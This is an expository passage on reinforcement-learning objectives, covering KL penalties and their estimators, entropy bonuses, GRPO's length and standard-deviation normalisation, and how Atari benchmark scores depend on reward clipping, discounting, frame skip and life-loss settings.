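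Part of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which usually preserves more variety than training without a penalty. But it also preserves the reference's bias, which is a problem if the goal is to use all good answers equally. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, stress that the ideal policy keeps the reference's ratios. In their simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions at every β above zero. Their reference policy only slightly favoured one region, so keeping its ratio looked like good coverage, but keeping a ratio of 15 to 1 would look much more like collapse.

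Researchers also disagree about whether to use the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), or the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that training on checkable problems often improves a model's single attempts but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. They partly blame the reverse KL, which has a reputation for concentrating the model on few answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reverse KL helps a model keep its earlier knowledge, because the model can improve one kind of answer without disturbing the others.

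The direction of the KL penalty can't fully explain differences in variety. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward-KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with transformed rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the transformation only changes the gap between the two rewards, which is equivalent to changing β. At the optimum, both penalties therefore preserve the reference model's relative probabilities for correct answers. If one penalty keeps more variety on such tasks, the reason must be the model's limits or the optimisation.

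### Entropy bonuses in language-model training

An entropy bonus is simpler than a KL penalty and takes less compute because it needs no reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether it works as well by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. GPT-4o-mini then judged the results against reference summaries. Longer answers can accumulate more entropy, so Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by the length of the answer.

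At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models over-optimised with every entropy coefficient, exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Training with a KL penalty was stable at the same learning rate. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six coefficients, even at half that learning rate. The largest model was stable at 10⁻⁷.

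Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms act when a model starts to drift. A KL penalty grows as the model's answers become less typical of the reference, which pulls the model back. An entropy bonus instead rewards an answer more the less likely the model was to give it, whether or not the answer makes sense. The size of the bonus also depends on the number of options, as in the example with ten actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, completely random text would earn a length-adjusted bonus of about 10.8α.

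They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewarded predictable text. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The entropy bonus therefore seems to be one cause of over-optimisation, but not the only one. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance.

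### The estimator can change the penalty

A language model can produce far too many answers for a program to calculate the KL divergence exactly. Programs estimate it from the answers that the model gives during training, token by token. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current model's. Two estimators are common:

- K1 = −ln r
- K3 = r − 1 − ln r

Both estimators give the correct reverse KL when averaged over the model's own answers, and K3 is usually less noisy. But a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient, and the gradient determines how training updates the model.

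Changing the model changes both the KL estimate for each answer and how often each answer occurs. If a programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the usual update accounts only for the change in how often answers occur, but if the programmer adds it to the loss, which the optimiser reduces directly, the update accounts only for the change in the estimate. A policy-gradient program that leaves out γ^t similarly follows only part of a gradient.

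Shah and colleagues worked out the consequences and tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using β values between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for the reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
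| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL for each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the KL term has no effect on the average gradient, so raising β only adds noise. An engineer could raise it from 0.05 to 1 and wrongly believe that this keeps the model closer to the reference.

Using K3 as the penalty in the reward can push the model away from the reference. When the model gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, K1 is negative, so subtracting it raises the reward and helps restore the token's probability. K3 is positive for that token, so subtracting it can lower the probability further.

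GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss, which changes the effect of β. In the example with the good and bad answers, if each answer is a single token, a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives the good answer an optimal probability of 0.9996. A forward-KL penalty with the same β gives it an optimal probability of 0.91, the same as a reverse-KL penalty with β of about 0.22.

K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage with Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the model's training. The figures for Llama were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. Part of it may instead come from a weaker penalty, because lower β generally gave better results and the same β can mean a stronger penalty with K3.

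The KL coefficient, β, changes the objective, but it can also make training more stable. In faster training systems, the model often learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. Shah and colleagues found that such training could become unstable without a KL penalty, and that K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it, although neither gives the exact gradient in that case. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to weight old answers to correct the gradient for different forms of the penalty.

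### Limits on each update, and coefficients that fall to zero

Some algorithms limit how far the policy can move in one update. This limit may look like a KL penalty in the code, but it applies to the distance from the agent's own recent policy, which changes as the agent learns.

Suppose a program solves the example with the good and bad answers at β = 1, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of the good answer by e. The good answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23, then to 0.45, and after ten rounds reaches 0.9996, which is the optimum for β = 0.1 with the original reference. With enough rounds the probability approaches 1 for any β, so β only affects how many rounds that takes. An engineer who occasionally resets the reference policy to the current model therefore weakens the original penalty.

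*FERPO* (2026) combines an entropy term, with weight τ, and a limit on the divergence from the policy that collected the latest data, with weight λ. For fixed weights, the target of each update is proportional to

π_old(a)^(λ/(τ+λ)) · exp(Q(a)/(τ+λ))

When learning stops, the new policy equals the old one. Setting the two equal in the update gives a policy proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). The entropy weight τ remains, but the KL weight λ drops out, as the learning rate does in Q-learning. In this calculation, λ is therefore a solver setting and τ is an objective setting.

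PPO limits its updates by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Çağatan and Akgün tightened this fraction to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus, but the model still over-optimised eventually because smaller steps did not change the objective.

In a short run, a limit on updates can still affect the final policy by determining how far the model gets. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that models often stay close to their starting point even without a KL penalty, because training usually stops before they converge.

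A coefficient that falls to zero during training can also leave the final objective unchanged. In the choice between a state with one action worth 1 and a state with ten actions worth 0.9 each, an agent that starts at α = 0.1 mostly goes to the ten-action state. Once α falls below 0.043, the one-action state becomes better, and at zero only the rewards count. To learn this, the agent must still try the one-action state often enough, and training must continue for long enough after α becomes small.

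With right-or-wrong rewards, lowering β to zero makes all policies that are always correct score equally again. How many different answers the final policy gives then depends on the path training took. In Dymetman's unrestricted three-token model, starting the low-β run from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse in diversity.

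## Length and standard-deviation normalisation in GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the language-model experiments above, divides by the length of each answer and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both divisions can change what the model learns, although they look like routine numerical details and an engineer can use GRPO without deciding whether to keep them.

The name stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers and a checker gives each one a reward R. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

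A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and training maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min[ w_it A_i , clip(w_it, 1−c, 1+c) A_i ]

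minus a KL penalty if the engineer wants one. The loss is the same expression with its sign reversed. Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and w_it is the current model's probability for token t divided by the probability under the model that wrote the answer. Clipping works as in PPO and has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

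Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. GRPO penalises each token by 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but by 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers therefore lose probability more slowly than short ones, and short right answers gain probability faster than long ones.

Maximising accuracy gives an agent no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another, but dividing by length favours long ones. This effect stops once the model always answers a question correctly, because all advantages are then zero. On a question the model can't master, the push towards long wrong answers continues as long as some of its answers are right.

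DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that dividing by answer length was partly responsible. They removed the division by standard deviation and replaced each answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

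They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. With both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward began to level off, and Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, while accuracy was about the same.

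Removing the length and standard-deviation divisions together doesn't isolate the effect of length. But dividing by the standard deviation treats all wrong answers in a group alike, so it gives no direct reason for them to get longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the length division in the PPO code of five open-source projects, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every text fills a context of the same length, so the divisor is constant.

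### Later tests of the length effect

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on right answers alone kept right and wrong answers at similar lengths, but when fine-tuning also penalised wrong answers, the wrong ones grew longer, as they had with GRPO. Penalties on wrong answers therefore affect their length, as the theory predicts, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of dividing by length from other effects of penalising wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones when training averaged over each answer separately.

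In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect minor in GRPO because the push towards short right answers and the push towards long wrong ones roughly balance. They found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In their setup, clipping removed more wrong answers than right ones, so the push towards short answers was stronger. When they trained a model that reads images and text, its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Multiplying each answer's term by its length stopped the answers from shrinking and raised accuracy. The balance they describe concerns average length, so it is compatible with the finding that wrong answers grow longer.

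Accuracy seems to depend little on the length division in GRPO itself. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its right answers or only its wrong answers, with and without the length bias. Removing the bias lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 34.0% to 33.7% when it trained on right answers, and from 35.0% to 33.2% when it trained on wrong answers.

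Another option is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that if a group has equally many right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones are ten times as long, the wrong answers then get ten times the total weight. But the gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers should contribute more terms if the goal is to maximise expected reward. The imbalance may make training less stable without being an error in the objective.

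### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

With right-or-wrong rewards, if k of G answers are right, the rewards' standard deviation σ is √(k(G−k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, leaving aside length and clipping, the update always points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. GRPO multiplies this direction by σ and Dr. GRPO by σ².

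| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A group with one right answer has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group in GRPO and 44% in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation σ thus gives relatively more weight to questions the model rarely or almost always answers correctly, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Evenly split groups still have the most weight. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) also notes that σ is at least 0.24 in groups of up to 16 that contain both right and wrong answers, so the division multiplies the update by only 2 to about 4.

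With either method, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. When Mu and colleagues generated eight answers per question, 53% of the questions in one common dataset and 73% in another produced such groups. DAPO discards these groups and samples others.

### From success probability to its arcsine

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identified the objective behind these weights. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. An update that maximises accuracy follows the gradient of p. With large groups, σ approaches √(p(1−p)), so GRPO follows

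∇p / √(p(1−p))

This is exactly the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the questions, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p. The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small improvement on a very hard question raises GRPO's objective more than the same improvement on a question the model gets right half the time.

The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy answers two questions correctly with probabilities 0.62 and 0, and another answers each correctly with probability 0.30.

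| Policy | Mean accuracy | Mean of 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.16 |

Mean accuracy favours the specialist, and the arcsine objective favours the policy that does equally well on both questions.

The exact curve depends on the group size. In groups of two or three, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so normalisation divides by a constant and the objective is again p. With groups of eight, the second policy still scores higher under Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, 0.67 to 0.64. Group size can therefore affect which policy is best, though it may seem to affect only the amount of computation. Programs usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and increasing this constant moves the objective back towards p.

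### A changed objective or a better step size?

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. An optimiser can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. In their simplified model, the curvature of a question's success probability p is at most proportional to p(1−p), so it is small for questions the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these questions larger steps. On this reading, the goal is still accuracy, and the division only helps the model reach it.

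Both readings describe the same update, but which one is right about the final policy depends on whether the questions compete for the model's capacity. If the model can improve on each question without affecting the others, training stops when every question's gradient is zero. Giving a question more weight doesn't change where its gradient is zero, so the weights affect only the speed of training. If the questions share parameters, training can also stop where improving on one question would make the model worse on another. Only the weighted sum of the gradients is zero there, so changing the weights moves the stopping point.

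Suppose a model has to divide its capacity between two questions. If it devotes a share x to the first, it answers the first correctly with probability 0.8x and the second with probability 0.6(1−x). Mean accuracy is highest at x = 1, where the probabilities are 0.8 and 0 and the mean is 0.40. The arcsine objective is highest at about x = 0.73, where the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.16 and the mean is 0.37. More training would not remove this difference, because the two objectives have different optima.

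If the model could answer both questions correctly every time, doing so would maximise both objectives. Davis and Recht note that under any increasing function of p, a flexible enough model trained to the global optimum will answer everything correctly. They see no reason to prefer any such function to p itself, but expect the practical effects to be hard to predict when there are many questions.

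Even without competition, the difference in speed can be large. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions, using a simple model of each one's success probability. GRPO improved the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. For a question with a single parameter, the log-odds of success, and exact gradients, climbing from 1% to 50% without dividing by the standard deviation takes about 30 times as long as climbing from 30% to 50%. With the division, it takes about 11 times as long. In a run that stops early, someone could easily mistake this delay for a different goal.

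### What real training runs suggest

In real models, questions fall somewhere between complete independence and direct competition. The main proof by Ge and colleagues assumes that the gradients of different questions don't interfere. When they measured these gradients in a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning grade-school mathematics, they found little overlap at the start but more as training went on.

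In the same setting, they compared GRPO with a version that only subtracts the mean. The two performed alike for the first 100 updates. By update 300, GRPO was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. This looks more like faster learning than a different final result, although the gap on easy questions may also have narrowed because accuracy was approaching its maximum. With a 7-billion-parameter model, there was no clear difference between the two versions on a training set that the model had already largely solved.

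Ge and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the larger steps without the extra weight. It selects questions with probability proportional to σ and then divides each update by σ. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update again follows the gradient of mean accuracy. On the largely solved training set, this method kept a small lead.

Using one divisor for the whole batch also avoids the change in weights. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this leaves the optimal policy of each update unchanged, because it multiplies all the advantages by the same factor. Using a separate divisor for each question breaks the paper's guarantee of convergence. If the questions have similar spreads, the choice hardly matters. In most of the control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, GRPO had nearly the same average score with and without the division.

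Removing the division can also cause problems. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making gradients noisier. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model received separate rewards for calling software tools correctly and for using the right format. It used the right format 76% of the time after training with GRPO, but never after training without the division. The paper's method, which normalises each reward separately, reached 81% and also had the highest accuracy. Since the model could learn both skills together, its failure to learn the format without the division seems to come from the search rather than the objective.

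### When a single question is enough

The argument about competing questions assumes that the same answer to a question always earns the same reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied a task where chance affects the reward. The model predicts the probability of an event, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Without division by the standard deviation, the best prediction is the true probability.

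A group of two answers shows how the division changes this. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and the answers are 0.7 and 0.9. The answer 0.9 gets a higher reward when the event happens but a much lower one when it doesn't, so 0.7 has the better average reward, −0.61 against −0.76. But dividing by the spread of two rewards turns any difference between them, however large, into advantages of 1 and −1. Since 0.9 gets the positive advantage 70% of the time, GRPO reinforces it.

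Bereket and Leskovec found this overconfidence in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own parameters. GRPO learned to give the lowest available probability to events with a true probability below one half and the highest to those above. Its predictions were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points without division by the standard deviation. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The average error was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. The division weighted the two possible outcomes of the same question differently, which changed the best answer. Competition between questions can't explain the simulation result, because the categories shared no parameters.

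Dividing by the standard deviation can also move the optimum when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, for example through a bonus for variety. For one such task, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated that this division would lower one answer's final share from 0.875 to 0.686 with groups of four. A trained 9-billion-parameter model reached a share of 0.695.

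### The effective KL weight

If training includes a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation σ changes the objective even for a single question with fixed rewards. GRPO divides the reward term by σ but not the penalty. For a given update, this has the same best policy as keeping the original reward and weighting the penalty by βσ instead of β. As the model becomes more certain of one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the βσ weight for large groups and studies the policies at which training settles.

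In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9. The table shows how often the model gives the good answer after training converges, with GRPO's usual penalty and large groups.

| β | Without dividing by σ | Dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.992 |

Removing the division while keeping β = 0.1 would therefore raise the share of bad answers from 0.8% to about 9%. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO at the same β would mix this effect with the difficulty bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by setting β to zero.

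The division also removes the influence of the reward scale. Doubling every reward also doubles σ, so the advantages stay the same. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of a question with two answers, the learned probabilities depend on which answer has the higher reward but not on how much higher it is. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a popular software library, the better answer gets a probability of at least 99.8%, provided its probability under the reference policy is not zero. This holds whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0.70 and 0.71.

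A small difference in reward may be meaningful if it comes from a reliable checker, but it may just be noise if it comes from a learned reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of the answers when a reward model gave dense, noisy scores. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, also found the division harmful when nearly all the rewards were alike, because the standard deviation was then close to zero.

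## What a reported Atari score measures

Papers about Atari agents usually report the agents' scores, but hardly any of these agents train to maximise points. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reports a Q*bert score of 42,927 for its algorithm BTR, a relative of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The human tester whose results the field uses for comparison scored 13,455.

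*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that researchers should state exactly how a benchmark corresponds to the states, actions and rewards in their mathematics. Clark and colleagues published settings that make this possible for the Q*bert score.

| | Reported score | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Game points in full | Each reward limited to between −1 and 1 |
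| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 per decision |
| Bonus for randomness | None | Entropy coefficient of about 0.003 |

Two terms in BTR's update contain the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. Once learning settles, most of their effect cancels, leaving a small entropy bonus.

The score also depends on how the agent is tested. After every million frames of training, the agent played 100 games of at most 30 minutes each. The published figure is the best average reached during 200 million frames, over three random seeds. Picking the best of about 200 noisy averages makes the figure somewhat too high. Random actions during the test also affect the score. In Phoenix, another Atari game, the trained agents scored about 330,000 when they always took the action they rated highest, but 194,000 when 1% of their actions were random.

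### Reward clipping

Some Atari games give single points and others give thousands, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that suits them all. DQN, the 2015 algorithm that made Atari a standard benchmark, therefore clips every reward to between −1 and 1. As Castro points out, the agent then receives the same reward for scoring 1 point as for scoring 1,000.

Clipping shrinks large rewards more than small ones, so it can change which policy is best, whereas multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant would not. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25. Suppose the agent has time to eat either one ghost or three pellets. The ghost would add 1,600 to the score and the pellets 75. After clipping, the ghost is worth 1 and the pellets are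 worth 3 in total, so an agent that trains perfectly on the clipped rewards eats the pellets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art, which tracks the typical size of the agent's value targets and rescales them for the network. The rewards keep their relative sizes, so the agent's goal stays the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In 32 of 57 games, it did at least as well as the agent trained with clipped rewards.

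In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored more in the long run. It played more safely, shooting at anything that moved, while the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents short-sighted. Training on unclipped rewards with too short a horizon can therefore lower the score.

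Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe clipping and discounting as ways of "sculpting the agent's objective". They compared clipping with Pop-Art in a different algorithm, A2C, with eight seeds per game. Clipping gave the better median score over 57 games, although in several, including Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy. One explanation, from *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is that in many Atari games, collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to be a good way to play. Clipping changes the agent's objective, but it often improves the score because the substitute objective is easier to learn and close enough to the real one.

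### Frame skip and the discount factor

Atari games run at 60 frames a second. Agents usually choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between. With the standard frame skip of 4, an agent makes 15 decisions a second.

The discount factor applies once per decision, so its meaning in seconds depends on the frame skip:

horizon in seconds = frame skip / (60 × (1−γ))

| Frame skip | γ | Horizon in decisions | Horizon in seconds |
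|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.9975 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 333 | 22 |

Suppose two agents both use γ = 0.99, and each can take a reward of 1 now or wait four seconds for a reward of 2. With a frame skip of 4, the later reward is 60 decisions away and worth 2 × 0.547 = 1.09, so the agent should wait. With a frame skip of 1, it is 240 decisions away and worth only 0.18, so the agent should take the early reward.

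To keep the same horizon in game time when the frame skip changes from 4 to 1, an engineer has to replace the discount per step with its fourth root, so 0.99 becomes about 0.9975. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give the general rule that the discount per step should be γ^δt, where γ is the discount per second and δt is the length of a step in seconds.

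Some researchers already set γ this way. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) trains agents to control a rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. Its experiments use different intervals between actions, so the researchers fix a horizon in physical time and calculate γ from it. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) points out a further mismatch between the usual definition of the return and its continuous-time counterpart, and suggests a simple correction.

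With the horizon matched, a shorter frame skip still makes learning harder. An action that lasts a sixtieth of a second changes the future less than one that lasts a fifteenth. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences between the Q-values of actions shrink roughly in proportion to the length of a step, so a small error in the estimates can put the actions in the wrong order. In their experiments, standard deep Q-learning methods failed at small time steps even with a correctly adjusted γ.

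In *Investigating Two Policy Gradient Methods Under Different Time Discretizations*, Farrahi (2021) found that PPO and SAC settings tuned for one interval between actions did not carry over well to others. Adjusting γ and other settings to the interval made the algorithms more robust, including on a real robot arm.

Frame skip also limits what an agent can do. An agent that acts on every frame can reproduce any sequence of actions available at a skip of 4, and can play many others, so its best possible score is at least as high. In practice, agents with larger skips often score higher. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to the smaller number of decisions in a game, which can make up for the loss of control. According to *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016), earlier researchers got their best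 results in the game Seaquest with a skip of 180, or one decision every three seconds. With γ at 0.99, such an agent would have a horizon of five minutes. Keeping the horizon at 6.7 seconds would require a γ of about 0.64. A test that changes only the frame skip can't show whether an agent does better because it has fewer decisions to learn or because it looks further ahead.

### What the agent sees and which buttons it has

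A single Atari image does not show which way a ball is moving, so most agents receive the last four images together, a technique called frame stacking. The stack covers about a quarter of a second of play with a frame skip of 4, but only a fifteenth of a second with a skip of 1. Changing the frame skip therefore also changes how much of the past the agent sees.

Frame stacking changes which ways of playing are available to the agent, though not how many points each one earns. An agent that can't see the ball's direction can't base its moves on it, however long it trains. Frame stacking therefore counts as an objective setting by the test of unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Castro concludes that Atari, as researchers use it, is a partially observable problem and not an ordinary MDP whose states are the images.

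The joystick and its button allow 18 actions, but in many games some of them have the same effect. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the joystick diagonally to the left does the same thing as pushing it left. Most software removes such duplicates, which leaves eight actions in Phoenix. For plain Q-learning, duplicates only make exploration less efficient. With an entropy bonus, they can also change the goal, as in the example of ten names for the same button.

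Castro tested these choices by training DQN agents on five games, including Q*bert and Phoenix, with five random seeds per setting. Changing the frame skip, the number of stacked images or the action set could each change the score a lot. Five seeds are not many, and if γ stayed the same, the frame-skip results may partly reflect a changed horizon. But every agent used DQN, so the differences can't come from a better learning method.

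### Ending an episode at a lost life

Many Atari games give the player several lives. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers of DQN ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but tested it on whole games. The agent therefore learned to expect no more rewards after losing a life, although in the test it could still score points.

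Ending a training episode whenever a life is lost is similar to a time limit that the algorithm treats as an ending, and it can change the best policy. Suppose the player can grab a key only by jumping to their death, and the next life starts with the key, which opens a door worth 10 points. The jump is worth nothing to an agent whose episodes end with each life, but up to 10 points, depending on the discount, to an agent that trains on whole games.

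If nothing carries over from one life to the next, the two objectives agree much better. A game with three lives is then three separate attempts, and an agent that maximizes its score in each also maximizes the total. Discounting complicates this slightly, because it gives an agent that trains on whole games a reason to hurry towards the next life if that life offers quick rewards.

Ending an episode when the agent loses a life can also help the search. Machado and colleagues note that agents trained on whole games often have trouble learning that losing a life matters. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software library for Atari research, found that the practice improved scores in some of the simpler games, but it cites earlier work in which agents did worse in other games because they couldn't learn the true consequences of losing a life.

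Castro repeated the DQN experiment with and without this setting and again found that it could greatly affect the score. Popular libraries have different defaults for the setting, so a researcher may have used or omitted it without choosing to.

| Library | Ends training episodes at a lost life by default |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | No |
| Gymnasium | No |
| CleanRL | Yes |
| Stable Baselines3 | Yes |

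BTR's score of 42,927 in Q*bert comes from training without information about lives. When Clark and colleagues let the algorithm use this information, the score rose to 130,348. In BattleZone it rose from 168,340 to 445,827, but in Name This Game only from 27,917 to 28,834. They also list Q*bert scores of 18,503 and 33,818 for two versions of Rainbow, the older algorithm that BTR builds on. In Q*bert, giving BTR information about lives therefore raised the score by a larger factor than replacing either version of Rainbow with BTR.

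### What a higher score can mean

When one algorithm scores more than another, it may have solved the same problem better, or it may have solved a different problem whose solution earns more points. If only one algorithm's discount factor, γ, was tuned, the scores alone can't show which happened. Xu and colleagues raised an otherwise unchanged agent's median score by almost half with a slightly higher fixed γ. If someone had introduced a new algorithm with the higher γ and compared it with the old agent at the lower one, readers could have credited the whole gain to the new algorithm.

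Clark and colleagues chose a discount factor γ of 0.997 for BTR because lower values "alter the optimal policy", so that even a perfect agent would miss points. They removed BTR's main components one at a time to measure what each contributes, but γ was not among them. Some of BTR's lead over algorithms that use 0.99 may therefore come from its longer horizon.

"Beyond the Rainbow" accounts for information about lost lives when it compares BTR with PQN. PQN's published scores relied on that information, so the paper retrains BTR with it. On a combined score for five games, where 1 is human performance, the retrained BTR reached 12.18 and PQN 3.86. Without that information, BTR scored 7.74, which is about twice PQN's score instead of about three times.

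### Does a common score make the comparison fair?

One could reply that none of this matters as long as all the agents are scored the same way. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this view of discounting. If a task has no discount and the designer adds one to make learning easier, the paper treats it as a hyperparameter of the algorithm and recommends scoring the agent without it. If discounting is part of the task, the score should include it, as in the paper's maze example, where discounting is the only reason to prefer a short route.

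The reply is sound if the question is which complete system earns the most points in these games, and if each system got the same amount of tuning. Clipping and discounting are then ways to earn more points, like the learning rate, and the test shows how well they worked. Requiring every agent to train on the real score would also be a bad rule. When Hessel and colleagues trained an agent on undiscounted rewards, it did very badly overall, although it beat some of the best agents of the time in Bowling.

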